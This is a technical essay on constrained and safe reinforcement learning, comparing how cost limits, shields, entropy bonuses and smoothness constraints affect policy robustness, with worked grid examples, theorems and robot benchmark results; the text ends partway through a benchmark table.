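# Do constraints during reinforcement learning make policies more robust or just weaker?

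## What is being restricted, and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used the method for game playing, walking robots, driving controllers and, more recently, language models.

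Some errors have serious consequences, so designers often restrict the agent while it learns. They cap how much damage it may do, forbid certain actions, penalize it for departing from behaviour they already trust, or keep it away from some situations. Any of these changes what the agent experiences, and so what it learns. People disagree about the effect. Some expect a restricted agent to learn behaviour that holds up better in unfamiliar conditions. Others expect it only to become less capable, and still others expect its failures to shift to cases the restriction does not cover. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because both "constraint" and "robust" have several meanings in this literature.

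### States, actions and return

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and J(π) is the average return of policy π. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π).

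Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a small example in its section *Q-learning*. An agent crosses a grid from a start cell to a goal cell, with a cliff between them. Gymnasium, a software library of test environments, includes a version called *Cliff Walking*, whose grid has four rows and twelve columns. The start is in the bottom left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. Each step gives a reward of −1, so the undiscounted return is minus the number of steps. The shortest route goes one step up, eleven right along the edge of the cliff, and one down, which makes 13 steps and a return of −13.

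### Cost limits and their price

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost c(s, a), and a limit d on how much of it a policy may run up on average:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and the policies that meet the limit form the feasible set. On the grid, suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1 to every visit to a cell directly above the cliff and sets the limit at 0. The edge route makes ten such visits, so it is outside the feasible set. The best feasible route goes two steps up, eleven right and two down, which takes 15 steps, 2 more than the edge route.

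The limit applies to the average cost. If d = 5 instead, the best policy flips a coin in the cell above the start, then takes the edge on heads and the detour on tails. Its expected cost is 5 and its expected return is −14, which is better than any fixed route that respects the limit. (Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random in this way.) But half of its walks run the whole length of the cliff edge. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to CMDPs because a cap on expected cost still allows rare catastrophes, and in some applications the acceptable probability of catastrophe is zero.

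How does a learning algorithm enforce a cost limit? The usual method folds the limit into the objective, in what mathematicians call the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Here λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed λ, maximising this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so λ is the penalty for each unit of c. On the grid, the edge route is worth −13 − 10λ after the penalty and the detour is worth −15, so the two tie at λ = 0.2. When λ is below 0.2, the agent does best to take the edge route.

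A designer could pick the price by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for robots that act on camera images and instructions, avoids this because the trade-off between reward and cost then depends heavily on the number chosen. Lagrangian methods adjust the price during training. After each round the algorithm measures the cost and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_C(π) − d))

where α is a small step size. The price rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. With d = 0 and α = 0.01, the edge route pushes λ up by 0.1 per round. Within a few rounds the price passes 0.2, the detour becomes the better route, and λ stops moving. With d = 5 things go less smoothly, at least if the agent always switches to whichever fixed route is currently best. The price climbs past 0.2, the agent switches to the detour, the cost drops to zero, the price falls back, and the agent returns to the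 edge. The process never settles.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found a smoother version of this oscillation in neural-network agents. Cost and multiplier rose and fell in waves, a quarter of a cycle apart, and the policy repeatedly broke its limit on the way to a solution. They damped the waves by letting the multiplier respond to the current size and trend of the excess as well as its accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) refines the update further with a controller that includes both the classic rule and the version by Stooke and colleagues as special cases. This kind of training matters for robustness because the agent has entered the forbidden region, been penalized for it, and learned what the boundary is like, which does not happen under every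 kind of constraint.

### Masks, reference policies and curricula

An action mask sets the probability of certain actions to zero in a given state. Masks often come from a shield, a separate component that checks actions before they take effect. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the risk of each action in each state, defined as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A pre-shield masks every action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. If every action exceeds it, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is too risky. Computing the risk requires a model of the environment, or at least of the parts that matter for safety, and the safety guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Robotics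 papers usually call a shield for continuous motions a "safety filter".

Another family of constraints penalizes distance from a reference policy. The objective becomes J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's action probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Language-model training uses KL penalties to keep a model close to an earlier version. If the reference picks uniformly among n actions, the divergence equals log n minus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. An "entropy bonus", which rewards randomness, is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference. Unlike a mask, a KL penalty with an ordinary reference forbids very little, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Designers can also combine these constraints, and *SafeDojo* uses both a cost multiplier and a KL penalty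 in one objective.

A curriculum restriction limits which tasks and starting states the agent meets, and which actions it can take at each stage. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) start a small simulated drone's training episodes only from states where their shield can find a safe way to continue. The drone never practises getting out of hopeless positions. This saves time and improved its final return in their tests, but it may also leave a gap in what the drone can do.

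A cost limit, a KL penalty or a curriculum shapes the policy during training and is then removed. A shield can stay in place during use, which changes what one should expect from it. Oh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a policy that is optimal behind the shield collects as much return as the best policy that is always safe, though that may be less than the best policy overall. The proof assumes an ideal shield, one that steps in only when an action would leave the largest region in which safety can still be maintained. It also assumes an unchanging environment and the same shield in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains competing robots, likewise pairs each policy with the shield it trained behind, because the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter". Neither result is a reason to expect the policy to perform well without the shield.

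### Three meanings of robustness

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy is trained in and those it is used in. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort shifts by what changes: the starting states, how states turn into observations, the implementation of the policy (such as a network rounded to fewer digits for cheaper hardware), how the environment responds to actions, or the reward. They argue that robustness to one kind of shift does not establish robustness to another, and that papers often claim general robustness after testing for one kind.

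In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot policy that acts on camera images. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

Even with the shift fixed, "robust" can mean three things.

- **Return under shift.** The policy still does its task well when conditions change.
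- **Obedience under shift.** The policy still respects the constraint when conditions change, whatever happens to the task.
- **Worst-case resistance.** The policy does as well as possible against the most damaging conditions in some stated set. Chen and colleagues write this as max over π of the minimum, over environments P in the set, of J(π; P).

A policy can earn a high return and still violate a constraint in every episode. Chen and colleagues tested policies for a simulated robot arm that operates a drawer, with a budget for joint strain. One policy, trained under randomly varied physics, reached 99.6% performance but never stayed within the budget. Another, trained with a cost limit that also penalised uncertainty about safety, reached the same performance and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. The two look equally robust if only task performance is measured. The comparison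 is a bit unfair to the first policy, because its training had no cost term to push it towards the budget. Still, it shows that varied training conditions do not by themselves make a policy stay within a budget.

Unlike the other two senses, the worst-case sense depends on a set of dynamics that somebody has to choose. It can apply to return, cost, or both. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) applies it to both, so the policy maximises its worst-case return while satisfying every constraint under the worst dynamics in the set. A policy trained with a plain cost limit in a single environment has no such guarantee, because its training established only that it met the limit in that environment.

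### The two-by-two comparison

To find out what a constraint did to a policy, one needs to train one policy with the constraint and one without it, then test each both ways. Leaving out some of these four measurements can produce almost any verdict. In the drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, for example, the constraint was a shield, the best possible return was 250, and the test conditions matched those of training. The policy trained without the shield averaged 222.1 when tested without it and 200.2 with it. The policy trained with the shield averaged 31.2 without it and 214.1 with it.

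Compare each policy in its own setting, and the constraint seems to cost 8 points. With the shield on for both, shielded training gains 14, although that is no more than the spread of the results. With the shield off for both, it loses 191. All three comparisons are correct, and they answer different questions. (The shielded training also included a charge for each correction and the restricted starting states, so the shield does not deserve all the credit or all the blame.)

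Testing robustness requires making the four measurements twice, once in training conditions and once under shift. Studies rarely do this. *ShieldNN* (Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues, 2020) did it for a simulated car that steers around pedestrians standing in the road, with a shield that corrects the steering angle. The shifted test moved the pedestrians by random amounts from where training would have placed them. The figures are the share of 200 test episodes in which the car hit someone.

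| Trained | Tested | Training conditions | Pedestrians moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| without shield | without shield | 8.5% | 34% |
| without shield | with shield | 0% | 0% |
| with shield | without shield | 44% | 60% |
| with shield | with shield | 0% | 0% |

With the shield on, how the policy learned makes no visible difference, because the shield does the avoiding. With the shield off, the policy that trained behind it is worse in both columns. Its generalization gap, the change from one column to the next, is smaller (16 points, against 25.5 for the policy trained without the shield) because it started from a lower level of performance. The gap therefore means little without the levels. Ferlez and colleagues trained only one agent per condition, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a difference of 8.5% against 44% is large.

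The table also omits kerb collisions. The shield covered pedestrians but not the sides of the road, and by the end of training the shielded agent was hitting the kerb in 30% of episodes, against 8% for the unshielded agent. Measuring only the constrained quantity would not have revealed this difference.

### The cliff with a slippery edge

Back on the grid, the edge route scores −13 and the constrained route −15. Now change the environment after training. Suppose that each visit to a cell above the cliff carries a probability p of a fall, that a fall costs 100, and that the walk then goes on from where it was. The edge route makes ten such visits, so its expected score is

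−13 − 10 × 100p = −13 − 1000p

The constrained route avoids those cells and still scores −15. It wins as soon as p exceeds 0.002, or one slip in 500 visits. At p = 0.01 the scores are −23 and −15. (In Sutton and Barto's original a fall also sends the agent back to the start, which makes falls dearer and the break-even point slightly lower.)

That break-even point corresponds to the multiplier of 0.2 at which the two routes tied earlier. A slip with probability p lowers the expected reward by 100p per visit, and 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. So subtracting λ from the agent's reward for each visit in training has the same effect on its choice of route as training it in a world where it slips at the edge with probability λ/100 per visit. One can read a cost limit as a guess about a hazard that is absent from training. If the guess is about right, the constrained policy does better when the hazard appears.

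A designer could also include the hazard in training instead of imposing a constraint. In *Q-learning*, Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms whose agents make one move in ten at random while learning. Such an agent steps off the edge with probability 0.025 per visit, more than ten times the break-even rate. Sarsa takes its own random moves into account and learns the longer, safer path without a constraint, while Q-learning ignores them and learns the edge route. But if the random moves gradually fade out, both algorithms end up on the edge.

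The grid also shows why it matters to test the agent without the constraint. Suppose a mask, instead of a cost limit, kept the agent out of the cells above the cliff. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns for every move in every cell, and suppose these estimates all start at zero. The estimate for each move the agent tries becomes negative, while the masked moves stay at zero because the agent never tries them. The masked moves therefore have the highest estimates. When the mask is removed, the agent moves into the cells above the cliff, where it hasn't learned which moves lead over the edge.

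Under a different shift, the edge is dry but the episode ends after 14 steps. The edge route takes 13 steps and reaches the goal, while the constrained route, a 15-step detour, does not. In the classification by Wibowo and colleagues, a slippery edge and a shorter time limit would arguably both count as changes in how the environment responds, so the type of shift does not settle which policy is more robust. Comparing worst cases does not settle it either, because the result depends on which conditions are included. If the set contains only slip rates between 0 and 0.01, the detour has the better worst case, −15 against −23. If the set also includes the 14-step limit, the detour's worst case is failing the task.

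## The view that constraints make policies more robust

A training algorithm selects policies for high return in training, and part of that return comes from accidents of the training environment, such as a simulated motor that responds instantly or a cliff edge that is always dry. A policy that exploits them will do worse in use than it did in training. The case for constraints starts from the idea that a restricted policy has less room to fit these accidents.

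A constraint can shrink the generalization gap without improving the chosen policy. Suppose a designer picks the highest scorer among 1,000 policies that would all do equally well in use, and quirks of training add normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each score. On average, the winner's score will overstate its performance in use by about 3.2. If a constraint leaves only 10 of those policies, the overstatement falls to about 1.5. The gap roughly halves, but the chosen policy is no better than before because all 1,000 were equally good. To improve the chosen policy, the constraint has to remove mainly policies whose high scores depend on quirks of training.

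Supporters of this view need a reason to think that a given constraint removes the fragile policies. Theorists have given the most precise reason for the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting randomly. Roboticists have a more practical reason, based on years of watching walking policies trained in simulation fail on real floors.

### Two routes, one of which may close

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds α times the entropy of the policy's action choices to the reward at every step. Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when it picks every action with equal probability. The coefficient α sets how much entropy counts relative to the original reward.

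Suppose an agent chooses once between two routes, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 9. If it maximises reward alone, it always takes the first. With the entropy bonus, the best policy takes each route with probability proportional to exp(reward/α). If the first route closes after training and the agent cannot see this, taking that route earns 0.

| α | Chance of taking the second route | Average reward, both open | Average reward, first closed |
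|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward only) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 10.00 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 9.73 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 9.52 | 4.28 |

At α = 1, the policy gives up 0.27 in reward while the first route is open and gains 2.42 when that route closes. At α = 0.1, it has almost no protection against the closure.

Randomising between the routes helps when nobody knows which one will close. A designer who knew that the first route would close more than one time in ten should send the agent down the second every time, for a certain reward of 9. Without such knowledge, the policy with the best worst case takes the first route with probability 9/19 (about 0.47) and earns 4.74 on average, whichever route closes. A large entropy bonus pushes the agent close to that mixture without using any information about closures.

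### The maximum-entropy theorems

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves two theorems that formalize this intuition, both for α = 1. In both, an adversary sees the policy and then alters the problem, within a budget ε, to make the policy do as badly as possible.

In the first theorem the adversary alters the reward from r to r̃. The permitted alterations satisfy

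E[ Σ log ∫ exp(r(s, a) − r̃(s, a)) da ] ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, the integral over all actions, and the average over the states that the policy visits. Because the cut in reward sits inside an exponential, a large cut to even one action uses up a lot of budget. The theorem states that the worst return over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective itself, meaning the ordinary return plus the entropy. Maximising the one therefore maximises the other.

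A one-step version with a finite list of actions is easier to check. If a policy is optimal for r with α = 1, its average reward under any altered r̃ is at least

log Σ exp(r(a)) − log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a))

In the two-route example, closing the first route changes its reward from 10 to 0 and leaves the second route's reward at 9. The expression then gives a guaranteed reward of 10.31 − 10.00 = 0.31. The policy actually earns 2.42, so the guarantee is correct but loose. At α = 10, the guaranteed reward is 3.31 and the actual reward is 4.28. At α = 0.1, the policy is guaranteed almost nothing.

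(In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine note something that seems to point the other way: for a fixed original reward, a higher α *shrinks* the set of altered rewards that the theorem covers. But the return promised over that smaller set also includes a larger entropy term. A low α promises less about more cases.)

The second theorem lets the adversary alter how the environment responds to actions, which is closer to what most people mean by a distribution shift. Here the budget limits a divergence that grows when the altered environment makes a transition rare that was common in training. The guarantee needs positive rewards, and it needs the agent to train on a different reward from the one the designer cares about:

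r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(next state | state, action)

T is the number of steps in an episode. The logarithm makes this reward pessimistic, since a fall in the original reward r from 10 to 1 lowers it as much as a fall from 100 to 10. The H term is the entropy of the environment's response, and it rewards the agent for staying where outcomes are already unpredictable, which leaves the adversary less to exploit. If a policy scores J̄ on the maximum-entropy objective with this reward, then its score with r is at least T · exp(J̄) in every permitted environment. That score still includes an entropy bonus, but a corollary gives the same lower bound on return without the bonus when the adversary may alter both rewards and dynamics.

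For discrete actions, Eysenbach and Levine show that the budget ε is at least the policy's entropy, added up over the episode. Raising α raises the entropy and therefore the range of environments covered, which formally links randomness to robustness. In the two-route example, the entropy is 0.58 at α = 1, out of a possible 0.69, and 0.0005 at α = 0.1.

These theorems apply to a widely used method, but their guarantees are limited. When an engineer adds an entropy bonus to an ordinary reward, the guarantee of robustness to changed dynamics applies to a different reward, the one whose pessimistic version is the reward used in training. To get the guarantee for the ordinary reward, the engineer would have to train on its pessimistic version, r̄. Computing r̄ requires knowing how noisy the environment is in each state, unless the noise is the same everywhere and the H term drops out.

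The theorem also covers an odd set of environments. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's worked examples, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. The adversary can shift the next state only if it also increases the noise, because a shift with the noise unchanged has infinite divergence. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a steady sideways push on a robot with nothing else changed. Taken literally, the definition also excludes a blocked route, because blocking makes a once-possible transition impossible. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge they do not know how their set relates to those normally used in robust control.

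### What happened when the obstacle appeared

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are broader than their theorems. In the main one, a simulated robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. They used the same code to train one policy with α = 0.01 and another with α = 0.00001, so the second is effectively an unconstrained baseline. They then tested both policies with a barrier of three small blocks across the direct path. The second policy, which was nearly deterministic, had learned one route and almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got round it.

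Eysenbach and Levine tested whether adding random noise to a policy would provide the same robustness as maximum-entropy training. Their navigation task had penalized regions near the start and a new L-shaped obstacle at test time. Adding noise to the reward-only policy let it get past the obstacle but also sent the agent into the penalized regions. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside those regions and more random later on, where varying its actions lost little reward.

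In a third task, a robot inserted a peg in a hole, and a search procedure looked for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time for small displacements. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded at larger displacements. In another test, the experimenters knocked the puck sideways mid-episode. Every policy succeeded despite small knocks, but only the one with the largest α succeeded despite big ones.

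This is good evidence for return under shift. The constrained and unconstrained policies faced the same new conditions, and the constraint carried no hint about barriers or holes. The gain does depend on α being fairly large relative to the rewards, as Eysenbach and Levine stress. Many implementations adjust α automatically to hit a target entropy, and a small target would buy little protection. (A KL penalty towards an ordinary reference policy is a different matter, since the reference may itself be nearly deterministic.)

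### Bounding the damage from bad observations

A policy can also fail because its sensors mislead it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary who may change every number in the policy's observation by up to a fixed amount at each step. The environment itself stays the same. Let π^wc be the behaviour that results when the adversary does this as harmfully as possible. They prove that

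J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ [2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)²] · E[D(π, π^wc)]

Here max|R| is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which the false observation can change the probability of any set of actions. The average is over the states the policy visits without interference. The bound means that a policy whose actions barely change when its observations change slightly cannot lose much return. This bound corrects an earlier version that omitted a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

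The bound on lost reward is smaller when false observations change the policy's action probabilities less, but it is rarely small enough to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 100, so it cannot lose more than 100. The bound multiplies the change in action probabilities by 20,000, so it is below 100 only when that change is less than 0.005 on average.

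Existing methods already penalise this distance, or a KL divergence that bounds it, with a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other robust training methods, Radial and WocaR-RL. Both bounds contain the same distance, which explains why practitioners kept finding that those methods worked better with the penalty added.

Adding the distance penalty to WocaR-RL made the policies much more resistant to attack but lowered their undisturbed return by between 5% and 25%. With WocaR-RL alone, a simulated two-legged walker (Walker2d) had an undisturbed return of 6,403, which fell to 185 under the worst type of attack. With the penalty, its return was 4,800 undisturbed and 4,444 under attack. On a running robot (HalfCheetah), the penalty lowered the undisturbed return from 5,666 to 4,786 and raised the return under attack from −89 to 4,397. The gain under attack was smaller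 on a one-legged hopper, from 596 to 1,151.

Andam and colleagues then treat robustness itself as a constraint, maximising J(π) while limiting the gap between J(π) and J(π^wc) to, for example, 20% of the current return. The old fixed weight can be read as a Lagrange multiplier held constant. Their methods update it during training, as Lagrangian methods do for a cost limit. The next table compares the plain distance penalty at a fixed weight with the version that learns the weight.

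| Simulated robot | Fixed weight: undisturbed | Fixed weight: worst attack | Learned weight: undisturbed | Learned weight: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

The learned weight helps a great deal on Walker2d and helps on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper it lowers the normal return by a third with no benefit. The testing was unusually hard, with 2,328 attackers trained against each policy in each environment. But the results should be read with caution, because Andam and colleagues selected the agents they report partly by how well they did under attack. The best tolerance also differed between robots, and the returns on Walker2d vary widely between episodes. The comparison includes no policy trained without a robustness term, so it only compares one restriction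 with another.

A tighter constraint did not always work better, either. The learned-weight version of Radial on HalfCheetah scored 4,680 under one type of attack when training allowed a 20% loss, but only 888 when it allowed 10%. This may be partly because the constraint in the code is looser than the one in the theorem. Andam and colleagues drop some terms to keep training stable, and calculate how far the resulting policy may exceed the limit.

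### Walking robots

Most walking robots learn in simulation, where policies can exploit the simulator's inaccuracies. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha et al., 2025) points out that simulators often leave out torque limits and let motors respond infinitely fast. Policies then come to rely on abrupt changes of torque that no real motor can produce. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019) had already described how training on reward alone often produces "bang-bang control", rapid switching between extreme commands. This can maximise the task reward, but it wears out real hardware.

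According to the robustness view, if a constraint rules out violent commands, it removes the policies that depend on performance real motors can't deliver, and the remaining policies should work better on the real machine. Testing this requires running both constrained and unconstrained policies on that machine.

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for two four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, using three reward terms and eleven constraints on such things as joint angles, torque, foot slippage and gait. The real robots crossed slippery hills, stairs, loose planks and leaves with hidden obstacles underneath, and Raibo climbed slopes of about 32° at 1 metre per second. In roughly 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, the measured costs for joint angle, speed and torque were at most 0.007, against a limit of 0.025, so these constraints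 still held outside simulation. However, Kim and colleagues report no results for unconstrained policies on the real robots.

Their comparison with reward-only training took place in simulation. They tuned a twelve-term reward by hand for Raibo, then used the same recipe to train a controller for Anymal C, a robot twice as heavy. That controller followed speed commands poorly and held its legs oddly, while the constrained recipe transferred well. Since each robot got a newly trained policy, the comparison shows that the designer's specification was robust. A limit on joint speed means the same thing on any robot, whereas a penalty weight tuned for a light robot may be far too weak or too strong on a heavy one. This helps engineers, but it doesn't show that one fixed policy holds up better when conditions change.

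Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used a simpler mechanism in *CaT*. Whenever the simulated robot violates a constraint, the algorithm scales down all its future rewards, as if the episode had some chance of ending there. Larger violations reduce the rewards more. They tested the resulting policies on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. One version averaged 79.4% success and exceeded the joint torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another, which expressed the walking task itself as a constraint, averaged 90.6% success and exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

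Chane-Sane and colleagues did not report an unconstrained policy on the real robot, but they did run a more constrained one. Their standard method switches off "style" limits, such as keeping the body level, on rough ground. When they left those limits on everywhere, success fell to 34.4% and torque violations rose to 3.7%. Keeping the body level works well on a flat floor, but a robot must tilt to climb a platform. *SoloParkour* (2024) likewise applies some limits only on flat or easy terrain, and tightens others gradually during training.

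A related line of work limits how sharply a policy reacts to its observations. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input, and Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, approximate this with a penalty on the policy's gradient. In *DAMP* (2026), which still uses it, the penalty is the average of

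‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖²

which is large when a small change in the state s greatly changes the probability of an action. This is close in spirit to the distance in the bound by Andam and colleagues. The purpose has mostly been more modest, though: as *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes, earlier work mainly wanted to stop robots from shaking. Chen, He and colleagues trained controllers for four different humanoid models this way.

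Other groups kept explicit limits. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth et al., 2023) compared methods for solving constrained MDPs on legged robots. *ECO* (2026) limits energy use in humanoid walking, according to *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko et al., 2026).

Panchal and colleagues ran the most informative recent test. They set separate limits for the upper and lower body of a Unitree G1 humanoid, with much tighter ones for the arms. Their penalty starts when a joint reaches 70% of its limit, so the policy learns to keep a margin. Without one, an optimal policy tends to operate right at its constraint limit, where a small change in conditions can push it over. They then attached a 1.2 kilogram weight to the robot's right hand, a load it had not carried in training. The constrained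 policy finished every run without help, while an operator had to step in to stop the comparison policy from becoming unstable.

That comparison policy was also restricted during training. Panchal and colleagues tested only three policies on the real robot: their own, a version of CaT, and one whose reward included strong smoothness penalties. They chose the two rivals that broke the limits least often in simulation. The least restricted policy, which had only a mild penalty on changes of action, was tested only in simulation. It had the highest task return there, 39.0 against 35.0, but broke one or another of the smoothness limits in 5% to 8% of time steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it would have fallen over on real gravel.

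It is hard to tell what caused the difference even between the policies that did run. The CaT version used the loose leg limits for its whole body, which let its arms accelerate thirty times as hard as the winning policy's. Some of the winning policy's smoother arm motion must come from that difference in limits. The policy with smoothness penalties is a fairer comparison, but a fixed penalty is itself a restriction, with a weight that the designer chose by hand.

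### Is it the constraint, or what the constraint knows?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that restriction itself makes policies robust. A torque limit reflects a real property of the motor that the simulator left out. If the simulator included that property, so that commands above the limit had no effect, an unconstrained policy might do equally well. On this account, the constraint helps only because it compensates for an inaccurate simulator.

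The robot papers contain a lot of evidence for the sceptic. Kim and colleagues took the limits on joint speed and torque from the robots' description files. Panchal and colleagues set theirs after measuring how the joints of an ordinary walking controller move. The style limits on Solo-12 are almost a controlled test of the objection, because they contained correct information about flat floors but wrong information about stairs, where they did a lot of harm.

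One decent reply is that information alone does not explain the result on Anymal C. The reward-only recipe also penalized joint speed, torque and body contact, so it contained much the same knowledge about the hardware, but in a form that stopped working when the robot's weight changed. Another is that the entropy bonus got the puck round a barrier despite containing no information about barriers. It encodes something closer to a preference than a fact, since it favors policies that don't rely on a single way of doing the task when another is nearly as good.

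I would put the sceptic's point at more than half right for walking robots and mostly wrong for entropy.

The difference helps predict when each constraint will be useful. A torque limit should help wherever the motor really has that limit, but a body-levelling rule should help only where the ground is flat. Similarly, the detour on the cliff grid helped only when the edge was slippery. An entropy bonus should help against unexpected changes that leave another route open, but do little otherwise.

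Researchers could test whether torque limits help walking robots by restricting the policy or by giving it information about the motors. They would train one policy with torque limits in a simulator that ignores them and another without limits in a simulator that models the motors properly, then run both on the same robot. If the second walked just as well, the benefit would come from the information about the motors. A third policy, trained with limits unrelated to the hardware, would show whether restriction has any effect by itself.

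## The view that constraints make policies weaker

In the training environment, a constraint can lower the best achievable return or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it. Write Π for the set of all policies and Π_C for the feasible set. Every policy in Π_C is also in Π, so

max of J(π) over Π_C ≤ max of J(π) over Π

This inequality holds for any environment and algorithm. On the cliff grid, the two sides are −15 and −13. The two sides are equal whenever the best policy already meets the limit. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use unconstrained training to estimate an upper bound on the return of a safe policy.

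The same reasoning applies to two versions of one safety requirement. Suppose a designer wants at least 90% of episodes to be free of unsafe steps. That is hard to optimise directly, so the designer instead requires the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to be at most 0.1. Every policy that meets this substitute also meets the original requirement. But a policy that takes ten unsafe steps in 5% of its episodes and none in the rest meets only the original, because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Since fewer policies meet the substitute, it can reduce return more than the original requirement would.

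The inequality compares only the best policies in one environment. It doesn't cover return in other environments (the detour on the grid earns more once the edge is slippery enough) or the policies an imperfect learner finds. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a set of benchmark results from a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, includes a simulated four-legged robot ("Ant") with a speed limit. The algorithm DDPG earned a return of 861 without the constraint and 2,078 with one version of it. On a humanoid robot, the algorithm TD3 earned 5,798 without the constraint and 6,179 with it. A different unconstrained algorithm, with more training, earned 9,116 on the same humanoid task, so TD3 had stopped far short of the best policy.

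### Three sources of loss

A constrained policy can earn less reward for three reasons. First, the best policy that satisfies the constraint may earn less than the best policy without it. Second, the constraint can block exploration. A robot may have to brush against a door frame many times before it learns to pass through without touching it. If training prevents every touch, the robot may never learn to do this, even though a clean passage satisfies the constraint. Third, the algorithm that enforces the constraint may be faulty.

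An experimenter who trains one policy with the constraint and one without it measures something else again:

measured loss = price + shortfall of the constrained learner − shortfall of the unconstrained learner

Each shortfall is how much worse the learner's policy is than the best policy available to it. Blocked exploration and faulty enforcement both increase the constrained learner's shortfall. Because of the last term, the measured loss can be negative, as it was for TD3 on the humanoid, even though constraints can never improve the best available policy.

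### How large the loss is

Safety-Gymnasium is the standard set of simulated tasks for this kind of comparison. In its Goal tasks, a robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding hazards, and level 2 has more hazards than level 1. In its velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results for four unconstrained algorithms and 16 constrained ones after 10 million training steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table shows some of these results, with return first and cost in brackets. TRPO and PPO are widely used unconstrained algorithms.

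| Method | Point Goal, level 1 | Car Goal, level 2 | HalfCheetah velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, unconstrained | 27.2 (46) | 32.2 (191) | 6,491 (734) |
| PPO, unconstrained | 25.4 (56) | 29.9 (194) | 6,922 (919) |
| CPO | 20.5 (29) | 3.6 (33) | 2,786 (5) |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 18.5 (23) | 3.7 (40) | 2,885 (9) |
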